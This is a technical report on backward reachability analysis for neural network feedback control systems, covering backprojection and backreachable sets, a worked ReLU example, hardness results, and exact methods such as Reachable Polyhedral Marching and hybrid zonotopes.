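# Backward reachability and backprojection sets for neural network control systems

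## What backward reachability computes

Backward reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds every state from which a dynamical system ends up in a chosen region. The region can be a goal or a danger, such as the space an obstacle occupies, in which case the method finds the states that lead to a collision. Most work applying it to systems controlled by a neural network dates from 2020 or later. Engineers want this analysis because ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a network is safe. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) notes that a controller can perform well in tests and still react badly to a small change in its input.

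Simulation can show that a system is unsafe, since one run that hits the obstacle is enough, but it cannot prove that a continuous system is safe. A proof has to cover all trajectories, and a continuous system has infinitely many possible starting states. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, gives this as the reason reachability algorithms work with whole sets of states.

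### The neural feedback loop

The physical system is the plant. Time runs in discrete steps, and a rule f gives the next state x⁺ from the current state x and the control input u. The state is a list of numbers, for instance a robot's position and velocity. A neural network π reads the state and sets the control input, u = π(x). Plant and network together form a neural feedback loop:

x⁺ = f(x, π(x)) = F(x)

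The closed-loop map F takes each state to its successor. With no noise, the starting state determines the entire trajectory.

Many of the methods assume a ReLU network, in which each hidden layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias vector and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry. The output layer does the same without the ReLU. The network is therefore a continuous, piecewise affine function, which means that its input space splits into regions and on each region it equals a linear function plus a constant.

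The analyst also has to supply four sets. The initial set I holds the states in which the system may start. The target set T is the region whose predecessors the analyst wants to find. The control limits U are the inputs that the actuators can deliver. The operating region X holds the states that can occur in practice. It matters more here than in forward analysis because the target set does not show which starting states are realistic. Rober, Katz and colleagues give velocity as an example. If the analysis allows very high speeds, the states that can reach an obstacle within the time horizon spread over a huge range of positions, even though nobody would start the vehicle at those speeds.

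### Backprojection sets and backreachable sets

The one-step backprojection set of T contains every state that the network drives into T in one step:

P₁(T) = { x : F(x) ∈ T }

This is the preimage of T under F. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) defines the sets further back recursively, with P₀(T) = T and Pₜ(T) the set of states x for which F(x) ∈ Pₜ₋₁(T). Pₜ(T) therefore contains the states from which the system is in T after exactly t steps.

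Because Pₜ(T) covers arrival at exactly step t, a system that enters T at step 2 and leaves by step 3 starts in P₂(T) but outside P₃(T), even though it has crashed. Mitchell uses "reach set" for arrival at exactly one time and "reach tube" for arrival at any time up to a horizon. Safety depends on the tube. For a loop with no free input, the backward tube over N steps is the union of P₀(T) through P_N(T).

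That union rule can fail when an input is free and the question is which states reach T *whatever* the input does. In Mitchell's counterexample, a point moves left along a line at a speed between 1 and 3, and the target is the interval [−1, 0]. Starting from 1, the point must eventually cross the target. At top speed it leaves the target at time 2/3, but at the lowest speed it doesn't arrive until time 1. There is no single time at which the point is in the target for every choice of speed, so the state 1 is in the tube but in none of the sets.

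The backreachable set drops the network and keeps only the control limits:

R₁(T) = { x ∈ X : f(x, u) ∈ T for some u ∈ U }

If the network respects the control limits, every state of P₁(T) in the operating region also lies in R₁(T), because F(x) ∈ T means that u = π(x) is an admissible input that leads into T. The converse fails because the network applies only one input at each state, and that input may well not lead into T even when another would. R₁(T) is therefore a very pessimistic warning zone, but it is comparatively easy to compute, and Rober, Katz and colleagues use it to mark out the region over which they then approximate the network.

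The literature defines the multi-step backreachable set in two ways. Everett and colleagues apply the one-step definition recursively, so their two-step set contains every state from which some pair of admissible inputs leads into T. Rober, Katz and colleagues take one step back from the previous backprojection set, or from a bound on it, which amounts to allowing any admissible input at the first step and using the network's inputs after that. This gives a smaller set that still contains the backprojection set, and Rₜ(T) denotes this smaller set from here on.

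### A running example

A one-dimensional system illustrates all of this and is simple enough to work through by hand. The plant is x⁺ = x + u, where the control input u shifts a point x along a line. The controller is π(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5, a network with a single hidden neuron. The operating region is [−3, 3], the control limits are [−0.5, 2.5] (the range of π over that region), and the unsafe set is T = [1, 2].

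A state x is in the backreachable set R₁(T) if x + u is in [1, 2] for some u between −0.5 and 2.5. The largest u gives the lowest such state, 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and the smallest u gives the highest, 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. Hence R₁(T) = [−1.5, 2.5].

For the backprojection set the ReLU has to go in, and it splits the closed-loop map into two branches:

- for x < 0, F(x) = x − 0.5
- for x ≥ 0, F(x) = 2x − 0.5

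For x < 0, F(x) ∈ [1, 2] would require x to lie between 1.5 and 2.5, so no negative state belongs to P₁(T). For x ≥ 0, 1 ≤ 2x − 0.5 ≤ 2 gives P₁(T) = [0.75, 1.25], which is one eighth as long as R₁(T). For example, the state −1 is in R₁(T) because an input of 2.5 would move it to 1.5, inside the unsafe set, but it is not in P₁(T) because the network applies −0.5 and moves it to −1.5.

For the second step back, we solve 0.75 ≤ 2x − 0.5 ≤ 1.25, which gives P₂(T) = [0.625, 0.875]. The negative branch again contributes nothing. The backreachable set at this step, R₂(T) = [−1.75, 1.75], contains the states from which some allowed input reaches P₁(T) in one step. The recursion of Everett and colleagues would instead give [−4, 3], which covers the whole operating region and so rules out no states.

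For x ≥ 0 the map doubles the distance from 0.5, because F(x) − 0.5 = 2(x − 0.5). Each step backward therefore halves that distance, and the backprojection sets shrink toward 0.5 without ever becoming empty. Over all times, they cover exactly the states above 0.5 and up to 2. The state 0.5 itself stays put, states below it move left, and states above 2 move further right.

### The two safety checks

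Suppose the system starts in I and has to stay out of the unsafe set T for N steps. There are two ways to prove that it does:

- **Forward:** compute the sets of states that the system can occupy after 0, 1, …, N steps from I, and show that each of them misses T.
- **Backward:** compute P₀(T), P₁(T), …, P_N(T), and show that each of them misses I.

In the running example with I = [0.6, 0.7], the forward check finds that the system occupies [0.7, 0.9] after one step and [0.9, 1.3] after two, and the second interval overlaps [1, 2]. In the backward check, I is disjoint from [1, 2] and [0.75, 1.25] but overlaps [0.625, 0.875]. Both checks find a collision at step 2, as they must when the sets are exact. The backward sets also show which starting states in I collide within two steps, namely those from 0.625 to 0.7. With I = [−1, 0.4], neither check finds a collision for any number of steps.

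Forward sets are suitable when the engineer knows one specific worst-case initial set beforehand. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), backward sets show in general the states from which safety holds. They remain valid when the initial set changes.

Exact sets usually take too much computation, so most methods enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. Proving avoidance requires an outer approximation, because a set that omits part of the true backprojection set can miss a starting state that leads to a collision.

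Enclosing sets in simpler shapes can also favour one direction of analysis over the other. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Everett and How, 2022) describes a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on where it starts. A forward method that encloses all the robot's possible positions in one convex shape also encloses the obstacle between the two routes, so the check fails even though the robot is safe. Backward sets from the obstacle never touch the robot's initial set. If the controller avoids the obstacle from every state, the true backprojection set is empty after one step and the computation can stop.

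### From motion planning to learned controllers

The word "backprojection" comes from robotics. Erdmann's *Using Backprojections for Fine Motion Planning with Uncertainty* (1986) describes how to plan motions under uncertainty by computing the regions from which a particular motion is certain to reach its goal. LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006) distinguishes between weak backprojections, from which the system may reach the goal, and strong ones, from which it must. Everett and colleagues adopted LaValle's terms but changed the definitions slightly.

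Backward reach sets were standard in control theory well before neural networks were used as controllers. Mitchell's 2007 survey of the algorithms found that methods that follow the moving set of trajectories usually ran forward, and some handled systems with hundreds of dimensions. Methods that use a fixed discretization of the state space, including Hamilton-Jacobi methods, usually ran backward. They handled nonlinear dynamics directly, but nobody had shown them working much beyond four dimensions. For these classical systems, switching direction taklittle more than a change of variables. Switching is harder with a neural network in the loop, because a network generally has no inverse.

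Vincent and Schwager (2020), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, computed exact preimages of ReLU networks. They followed a pendulum 50 steps forward and 50 backward in 87 seconds on a laptop, but their network was a learned model of the pendulum, not a controller attached to a known plant. Everett and colleagues addressed the controller problem in 2021 with a method that produces only inner approximations, which are regions from which the system certainly reaches the target. These help with reaching goals but cannot certify that a system avoids an obstacle.

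Outer bounds followed in 2022. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backward over quantized states to analyse ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft to prevent collisions with other aircraft. Rober, Everett and How used linear programs to bound backprojection sets over several steps for linear plants. A linear program (LP) minimizes or maximizes a linear function of real-valued variables subject to linear equations and inequalities, and solvers handle even large ones quickly. Later that year, Rober, Katz and colleagues used mixed-integer linear programs to extend the approach to nonlinear plants. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. This lets it express either-or choices, such as the two branches of a ReLU, but solving it takes much more computation.

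Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, observe that backward analysis of these systems has received far less attention than forward analysis, which they attribute to the limited scalability of known techniques.

### One name, several sets

These papers use the phrase "backward reachable set" in different senses. Everett and colleagues use it for the states from which some admissible input leads into the target, which is the backreachable set above. Akinwande and colleagues use it for the states that the neural network controller itself drives into the target, and they say that this departs from earlier usage. They describe the older sense as reaching the target "under any admissible control", where "any" must mean "some", because the definition in Rober, Katz and colleagues requires only that one suitable input exist.

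Reading "any" as "every" gives yet another set, which is also in use. Slides by Mitchell (2007) label the backward reach set "uncontrollably unsafe", meaning that its states end in the unsafe region whatever the control does. For Vincent and Schwager, the backward reach set is the preimage of the network alone. In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) take it to be the preimage of whatever map the analyst supplies, so it accounts for a plant only if the map includes one.

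The running example shows how much these readings differ. For the network alone, [1, 2] must represent a range of control inputs.

| Condition on the state x | Authors who call this set "backward reachable" | Result for [1, 2], one step back |
|---|---|---|
| Some admissible input leads into the target | Everett and colleagues | [−1.5, 2.5] |
| The network's own input leads into the target | Akinwande and colleagues | [0.75, 1.25] |
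| The network's output lies in the target | Vincent and Schwager | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Every admissible input leads into the target | Mitchell, in the slides | empty |

From here on, this report uses "backprojection set" for the states that the neural network controller drives into the target set, and "backreachable set" for the states that some admissible input can drive there, even where the cited papers use different names.

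## Why a neural network is hard to run backward

Running a neural network forward takes only multiplication, addition and an activation function at each layer. Running it backward means finding every input that yields a given output. Most networks have no formula for this, because different inputs can produce the same output. In a feedback loop, the difficulty this causes depends on the plant as well as the network.

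### How a network loses information

ReLU(z) is 0 for every z ≤ 0, so an output of zero could have come from any of those inputs. Rober and colleagues point out that propagating a set backward through such a function can give an infinitely large set.

Weight matrices lose information too. If the rank of a matrix is lower than its number of inputs, the input can move in some directions without changing the output. This is nearly always true of a controller's output layer, since it maps many hidden neurons to a few control inputs. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, give the example of the map y = −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ + 2. The preimage of the output interval [2, 3] is the band 0 ≤ −0.46x₁ + 0.32x₂ ≤ 1, which extends to infinity in both directions.

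They then invert a ReLU on top of this, which amounts to finding the preimage of [2, 3] under y = −0.46 ReLU(x₁) + 0.32 ReLU(x₂) + 2. The ReLUs divide the plane into four quadrants, and each needs its own calculation:

- where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, the preimage is the part of the band in that quadrant
- where x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ > 0, it is the strip with x₂ ≤ 3.125
- where x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, it is empty
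- where neither is positive, it is the whole quadrant, because y = 2 throughout.

Together these pieces form a nonconvex set. The points (−1, 3) and (2, 6) belong to it, but their midpoint (0.5, 4.5), which gives y = 3.21, does not. For a single ReLU layer and a single output value, the preimage is convex. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) finds a point in it with a linear program, where each positive output gives an equation and each zero output gives an inequality. With a second layer, even a single output value can have a nonconvex preimage.

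The pieces can also lie far apart. Forets and Schilling trained a network with six hidden neurons to approximate x²/20 and computed which inputs give an output between 100 and 105. These inputs form two intervals, [−80.88, −77.35] and [68.46, 71.48].

The main practical difficulty is the number of pieces. Every hidden neuron is either on (positive input) or off, so k hidden layers of n neurons allow up to 2^(kn) patterns, each with its own polyhedron. For two layers of 100 neurons, the maximum is 2²⁰⁰. Many of these patterns never occur, and Forets and Schilling found that most of the sets were empty in their experiments with wide layers. The number of inputs also limits the number of pieces. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) state in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that a network with d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n neurons has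 on the order of n^(kd) linear regions. With two layers of 100 neurons, that is about 10⁸ regions for a two-dimensional state and about 10²⁴ for a six-dimensional one.

### Testing one state is easy

We can still test whether a particular state x belongs to Pₜ(T) by simulating the loop from x for t steps and checking whether the final state is in T. This takes t forward evaluations of the network and doesn't require the network to have an inverse.

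Describing the whole backprojection set, for instance as a list of polyhedra, is hard. Rober and colleagues mean this task when they call the exact set computationally intractable. Testing a grid of states doesn't describe the whole set, because even a grid with 100 values per coordinate leaves gaps, and in six dimensions that grid already requires 10¹² tests.

### Hardness results

Deciding whether a ReLU network maps any state in a given region into the output set is simpler than describing the preimage, but it is still NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verification algorithm for ReLU networks, stated this result, but its proof had gaps. For example, one component that was supposed to force each input close to 0 or 1 also accepted everything in between. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof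 in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of its three literals (variables or negated variables) is true, and asks whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The network has one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable, and it computes

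y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − ½| − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ)

where sⱼ adds up the literals of clause j, with xᵢ for a variable and 1 − xᵢ for its negation. Two ReLUs are enough to compute each absolute value. The first sum reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and the second sum is zero only if every clause is satisfied. The output n/2 therefore has a preimage exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The result carries over to feedback loops, because a plant can simply store the control input as a coordinate of the next state.

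The same paper attributes the difficulty to finding the ReLUs' on/off pattern. Once the pattern is known, a linear program solves what remains, so the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is below a fixed bound.

Computing the complete preimage is harder still. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) introduced the task of counting a network's unsafe inputs, and *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes exact preimage computation as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a puzzle like the one above. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) instead gives a method for finding a set that, with high confidence, covers a chosen share of the preimage and contains few points outside it. Such a set may help estimate how much of the state space is dangerous,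 but it isn't an outer approximation, so it can't be used to prove that a system avoids an obstacle.

Inverting a network is still hard in the worst case when some error in the output is allowed. *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models* (Keles and Hegde, 2023) shows that deciding whether any input brings the output within a given distance of a target point can take time exponential in the number of inputs, under standard assumptions about 3-SAT and related problems.

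The results are less discouraging for systems with few state variables. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that, under one of the same assumptions, enumerating the linear regions is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Its running time is polynomial in the network's width when depth and input dimension are fixed. But if depth can grow without limit, checking whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard, even for a network with a single input.

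These are all worst-case theorems about networks that someone could construct, often to encode another hard problem. They don't show that a particular trained controller is hard to analyse. For example, Vincent and Schwager's pendulum network was small enough for exact preimages to be computed. The theorems also don't rule out loose outer approximations, since the whole operating region is one and requires no computation. The practical question is how tight a bound the analyst can compute in the time available.

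### The plant can undo the loss, or cause it

A controller without an inverse can still produce a closed-loop map that has one. In the running example, π(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5 gives the same control input, −0.5, for every x ≤ 0. The input alone cannot tell −1 from −2. But the plant adds the input to the old state, so the two states move to −1.5 and −2.5 and remain distinct. The closed-loop map is strictly increasing, and its inverse is easy to write down:

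- for y < −0.5, F⁻¹(y) = y + 0.5
- for y ≥ −0.5, F⁻¹(y) = (y + 0.5)/2

With the same plant x⁺ = x + u but the controller u = −ReLU(x), negative states stay where they are and every x ≥ 0 moves to exactly 0. If the unsafe set is [−0.1, 0.1], its one-step backprojection set is [−0.1, ∞). This set is unbounded even though it is exact, because the controller sends every positive state into the unsafe set. It becomes bounded only when states are restricted to an operating region. With X = [−3, 3], it is [−0.1, 3]. An unsafe set just to the right of zero, such as [0.05, 0.1], has no predecessors.

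Conversely, the controller u = −x is invertible, but the loop sends every state to x − x = 0. Whether the network is invertible therefore doesn't determine whether the loop is.

### Continuous time is an exception

If the controller acts continuously instead of in steps, the plant follows the differential equation ẋ = f(x, u), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, and the closed loop is ẋ = f(x, π(x)) = g(x). The important condition is that g is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant L, the values of g at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. ReLU networks are always Lipschitz, so g is too if f is Lipschitz in both the state and the input.

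Under this condition, only one trajectory passes through each state, so two trajectories can never merge. Mitchell explains that negating the vector field of a differential equation reverses time, so the system ẋ = −g(x) follows the same paths in the opposite direction. Computing g only requires running the network forward. An algorithm designed for forward reachability can therefore compute backward sets by running on the reversed system.

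For the plant ẋ = u with u = −ReLU(x), a positive state decays toward zero without reaching it. The reversed equation is ẋ = ReLU(x), under which positive states grow by a factor of eᵗ in time t. The states that end in [−0.1, 0.1] after time t are therefore those that start in [−0.1, 0.1eᵗ]. The upper end of this starting interval is about 2 after three time units, whereas the set in the discrete-time version was unbounded after one step.

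Digital controllers usually don't act continuously. They sample the state, compute an input and hold it until the next sample. If the holding period is h, the same plant and controller give

x(h) = x(0) − h · ReLU(x(0))

With h = 0.5, positive states halve and the map has an inverse. With h = 1, all positive states land on 0, as in the discrete case above. With h = 1.5, positive states overshoot 0. The state 1 lands on −0.5 and the state −0.5 stays where it is, so −0.5 has two predecessors.

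Reverse integration fails here because it needs the input that the controller held during the period. That input, π(x(0)), depends on the state the analyst is trying to find. Mitchell's conditions for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, require every jump to have an inverse. The jump at each sampling instant has none, because the controller replaces the old held input with a new one and the new state does not record the old value.

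Fast sampling can restore invertibility. For the plant ẋ = u, different starting states always lead to different end states if hL < 1, where L is now a Lipschitz constant of the controller. Froese, Grillo and colleagues show that finding the smallest such constant is NP-hard. But any upper bound on it works, and multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives one quickly.

### Why not use invertible networks?

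Some networks are invertible by design. Keles and Hegde mention generative models built from real NVP transformations, whose layers are invertible. A simpler change is to replace ReLU with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. Lei and colleagues note that one can then recover each layer's input exactly if the layer's weight matrix has full column rank. Another approach keeps an ordinary architecture and adds a term to the training objective that rewards invertibility.

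Even an ordinary ReLU layer can be one-to-one if it has enough neurons. Puthawala and colleagues showed that a layer with d inputs is one-to-one exactly when the weight rows of the active neurons have rank d in every linear region. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) proves that checking this criterion is coNP-complete, which again rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The paper also gives an algorithm whose search tree has at most (d + 1)^d nodes, or 117,649 for six inputs, so the check is realistic for small d.

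Rober and colleagues don't rely on invertible architectures or training because that would severely limit the systems their analysis covers. A verifier normally has to assess a controller that an engineer has already built. Most controllers also have the wrong input and output dimensions to be invertible. For example, a network that maps six state variables to three control inputs can't be one-to-one, whatever its layers. Even an invertible controller doesn't guarantee an invertible closed loop, as u = −x shows.

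Even when a network has an inverse, its preimages can be complicated. The inverse of a leaky ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the preimage of a box can consist of many polyhedra. Forets and Schilling tried enclosing the preimage in a box after each layer of a small leaky ReLU network. This was about 100 times faster than the exact calculation but gave a coarser result. With ordinary ReLUs, the preimage is generally unbounded, so a box around it is useless.

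### Ways around the inverse

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that no scalable algorithm directly solves the equation for the backward set. Existing methods avoid computing a general inverse in one of three ways.

An algorithm can enumerate the linear pieces of a ReLU controller and solve for the predecessors on each piece, which gives exact sets as long as the number of pieces is manageable. If the controller selects from a short list of commands, the analyst can instead step the plant backward under each command and keep the states where the network selects that command.

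The remaining approach starts with a region that must contain all the predecessors, such as the backreachable set. A forward analysis bounds the network's output over that region, and an optimizer then finds how far the states that could reach the target under those bounds extend in each direction. General preimage algorithms such as INVPROP and PREMAP also replace the network with linear bounds, according to Albool and Shoukry, and tighten them by splitting the input region. These methods produce approximations whose tightness depends largely on how small the starting region is.

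## Exact backward sets for ReLU controllers and linear plants

A linear plant moves the state by x⁺ = Ax + Bu, where A and B are fixed matrices. With a ReLU network as its controller, the closed-loop map is piecewise affine, like the network itself. On each of the network's linear regions, π(x) = Kx + k for some matrix K and vector k, and substituting this into the plant gives

F(x) = (A + BK)x + Bk = Mx + g

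with M = A + BK and g = Bk. The plant adds no boundaries of its own, so the regions of the controller serve for the whole loop.

### Predecessors on one region

Linear inequalities describe both the region, {x : Cx ≤ d}, and the target set, {x : Hx ≤ h}. A state in the region moves into the target exactly when H(Mx + g) ≤ h, so the predecessors in that region are

{ x : Cx ≤ d and HMx ≤ h − Hg }

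This is again a polyhedron, and P₁(T) is the union of these polyhedra over all regions.

Working backward on a single region is easy because the formula doesn't invert M. If M flattens the region in some direction, the set of predecessors extends along that direction to the region's boundary. The forward step is harder when M is singular, because describing the image of a polyhedron then requires a projection, which Vincent and Schwager compute by block elimination.

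In the running example, the target [1, 2] consists of the inequalities x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −1, and there are two regions:

- for x ≤ 0, M = 1 and g = −0.5, so the formula requires x ≤ 2.5 and −x ≤ −1.5. No x ≤ 0 satisfies the second inequality.
- for x ≥ 0, M = 2 and g = −0.5, so it requires 2x ≤ 2.5 and −2x ≤ −1.5, which gives [0.75, 1.25].

The union is [0.75, 1.25], as before. For the next step back, each polyhedron found so far becomes a target. If there are p of them and the loop has r regions, the next set can have up to pr polyhedra, so t steps can produce as many as rᵗ.

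### Reachable Polyhedral Marching

Using the formula requires a list of the regions. For a network with N hidden neurons and n inputs, Vincent and Schwager cite an empirical estimate of about Nⁿ regions. Their algorithm, Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), finds these by walking from each region to its neighbours:

1. Run the network on one state and record which neurons are on.
2. Turn this pattern into a region. With the pattern fixed, every neuron's input is an affine function of x, so the requirement that it stay positive or nonpositive is one linear inequality. The pattern also determines M and g.
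3. Remove the redundant inequalities. To test one, the algorithm leaves it out and maximizes its left-hand side subject to the others, which is a linear program. If the maximum still respects the limit, the inequality was redundant. A cheaper test with a bounding box catches up to 90% of the redundant ones first.
4. Apply the preimage formula and store the resulting polyhedron if it isn't empty.
5. Cross each remaining boundary to find the pattern on the other side, and put that pattern on the list if it is new.
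6. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

In step 5, crossing a boundary switches the neuron that defines it. This changes the input to later layers, so other neurons may have to switch too. Vincent and Schwager prove that only two kinds of neuron can be affected: those whose own boundary coincides with the one being crossed, and those whose input is zero throughout the current region. The algorithm rechecks these layer by layer and leaves the others unchanged. Because the regions connect through shared boundaries, the walk eventually visits all of them. In the running example, it could start at x = 1, where the neuron is on and the only boundary is x = 0. Crossing it switches the neuron off and completes the search.

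A user can stop RPM early, and the polyhedra found so far form an inner approximation of the backward set. One polyhedron is enough to prove that a network is unsafe, but proving safety requires the full search. Vincent and Schwager tested four ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, for whether they ever advise "Clear of Conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. RPM found a violation in two of them within 0.01 seconds, while the fastest existing exact method, which works through the network layer by layer, took 5 to 7 seconds. On the two safe networks, where it had to complete the search, RPM was slower, taking 20 and 32 seconds compared with 9 and 17 for the layer-by-layer method.

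### Writing the loop as one network

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, describe RPM as applicable only to networks in isolation. For a linear plant, though, it is easy to rewrite the whole loop as a network. The plant adds Ax to the controller's contribution, so the network has to carry x past the hidden layers, and ReLUs can do that because

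x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The running example becomes F(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 0.5, a network with two hidden neurons. In general, these extra neurons introduce boundaries at zero that split regions unnecessarily. Shifting the input avoids this when the operating region is bounded. For example, on [−3, 3], x equals ReLU(x + 3) − 3, and the neuron stays active inside the interval.

Vincent and Schwager also obtain Pₜ(T) without computing the intermediate sets, by connecting t copies of the one-step network in series and running RPM on the combined network.

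For nonlinear plants, they train a ReLU network to imitate the plant, so the resulting sets are exact for that network but not for the physical system. For example, their pendulum model, run backward 50 steps from a small set around the resting position, gave only starting states with positive angles, although a real pendulum behaves the same way on both sides. Their most ambitious example is an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. It chains three networks: one predicts the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading, the controller turns the image into a rudder angle, and the third predicts the next state.

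| System, with two state variables each | Steps in the network | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 12 neurons per step | 50 | 2,781 | 87 seconds |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 40 neurons per step | 10 | 33,946 | 16 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft | 1 | 93,298 | 44 hours |

The first two ran on a 2013 laptop and the third on a desktop computer. The region count depends on much more than the number of neurons. For the 50-step pendulum network, which has 600 neurons, the estimate Nⁿ gives 360,000 regions, more than a hundred times the actual number.

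Vincent and Schwager cut the oscillator's time from 16 minutes to one by showing that its map is a homeomorphism (continuous, with a continuous inverse). A connected target then has a connected preimage, so RPM can start inside the preimage and skip every region that doesn't touch it. It visited 2,735 regions instead of 33,946. The map is a homeomorphism if, for each r, the determinant of the top-left r × r block of M is nonzero and has the same sign in every region. The running example passes this test because its slopes, 1 and 2, are both positive. Checking the regions of the one-step map is enough for any number of steps, because a composition of homeomorphisms is also a homeomorphism.

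The taxiing model passes too, and Vincent and Schwager were surprised at how many ordinarily trained networks do. The effect of fast sampling on invertibility plausibly explains this, since these networks model short time steps (0.1 seconds for the oscillator and 0.2 seconds for the aircraft) over which the state changes little. For the aircraft, they computed backward sets over 51 steps, starting from small sets around two stable equilibria. They applied the one-step map repeatedly, because a network of 51 copies joined end to end would have been unmanageable, and merged polyhedra after each step. The final sets still consisted of 13,805 polyhedra.

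### Hybrid zonotopes

Zhang and colleagues avoid listing regions altogether. They store a backward set as one algebraic object, a hybrid zonotope. An ordinary zonotope consists of a centre c plus a sum of fixed vectors, the generators, each multiplied by a factor that varies freely between −1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope also has binary generators, whose factors must be exactly −1 or 1, and linear equations that tie the factors together:

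Z = { c + Gᶜξᶜ + Gᵇξᵇ : Aᶜξᶜ + Aᵇξᵇ = b, ξᶜ ∈ [−1, 1]ᵖ, ξᵇ ∈ {−1, 1}^q }

The columns of Gᶜ are the p continuous generators, and the columns of Gᵇ are the q binary generators. Fixing the binary factors leaves a convex polytope, which may be empty, so one hybrid zonotope can represent a union of up to 2^q polytopes.

This is just what a ReLU needs. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −α and β. The pairs (z, y) with y = ReLU(z) form two line segments, one for "off" and one for "on". Zhang and colleagues describe both with four continuous factors and one binary factor s:

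z = β/2 − (α/2)ξ₁ − (β/2)ξ₂ − (α/2)s

y = β/2 − (β/2)ξ₂

ξ₁ + ξ₃ + s = 1

ξ₂ + ξ₄ − s = 1

If s = 1, the last equation becomes ξ₂ + ξ₄ = 2, which forces ξ₂ = 1. Then y = 0 while z ranges over [−α, 0], so the neuron is off. If s = −1, the third equation forces ξ₁ = 1, and then y = z, with both ranging over [0, β].

Linking the neurons layer by layer gives the graph of the controller, the set of all pairs (x, π(x)) with x in the operating region. Each neuron contributes four continuous generators, one binary generator and three equations (the third connects its input to the previous layer), so the encoding grows linearly with the number of neurons. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) used an earlier encoding that grew exponentially.

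The backward set now takes one more group of equations. Write a point of the graph as c_π + G_πξ_π and a point of the target as c_τ + G_τξ_τ, with both kinds of generator collected in G. The plant sends the pair (x, u) to Ax + Bu, so the pairs that lead into the target are those with

[A B](c_π + G_πξ_π) = c_τ + G_τξ_τ

for some admissible target factors ξ_τ. The x-coordinates of these pairs form exactly P₁(T). Computing the set means stacking matrices, with no search and no optimization.

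In the running example the target is 1.5 + 0.5ξ_τ, so the new equation is x + ReLU(x) − 0.5 = 1.5 + 0.5ξ_τ. If the neuron is off, x = 2 + 0.5ξ_τ, which is at least 1.5 and contradicts x ≤ 0. If the neuron is on, x = 1 + 0.25ξ_τ, so x ranges over the interval [0.75, 1.25].

For further steps, each result becomes the next target. This recursion keeps only trajectories that stay in the operating region at every step. It misses any trajectory that leaves the region and comes back to hit the obstacle, so for a safety proof the region must be large enough to rule out such trajectories.

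### Deciding whether the set meets the initial set

The controller is unsafe at step t if some state belongs to both Pₜ(T) and the initial set I. Zhang and colleagues write such a state once with the factors of Pₜ(T) and once with those of I, and equate the two expressions. A mixed-integer linear program then minimizes the largest absolute value of the continuous factors, subject to these equations and with the binary factors restricted to −1 and 1. The sets share a state if the minimum is at most 1, and are disjoint if it exceeds 1 or the equations have no solution. Because the sets are exact, solving one such program per step determines whether the controller is safe or unsafe at that step.

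The first test is a double integrator, a point on a line with position and velocity as its state and acceleration as its control input. The controller has 15 hidden neurons, plus two ReLUs that clip its output to [−1, 1]. Five backward steps produced a set with 352 continuous generators, 85 binary generators and 265 equations. Building all five sets took 0.045 seconds. Solving the five mixed-integer programs took 0.64 seconds and proved the system safe. The two linear-programming methods of Rober, Everett and How, which relax the network and keep one box per step, took 1.2 and 11.7 seconds on the same problem. Their boxes overlapped the initial set, so both methods raised a false alarm.

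The second test is a ground robot with four state variables and a controller of the same size. Building the sets took 0.012 seconds and the safety check 0.75 seconds. For nonlinear plants, *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2023) uses the same representation but computes outer approximations.

### Where the cost goes over many steps

The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, but it often grows far more slowly. The oscillator had 248 regions for one step and 33,946 for ten, compared with a worst case of 248¹⁰, or about 10²⁴. In the running example, t steps allow 2ᵗ on/off patterns, but only t + 1 of them occur, because once the state is negative, it stays negative.

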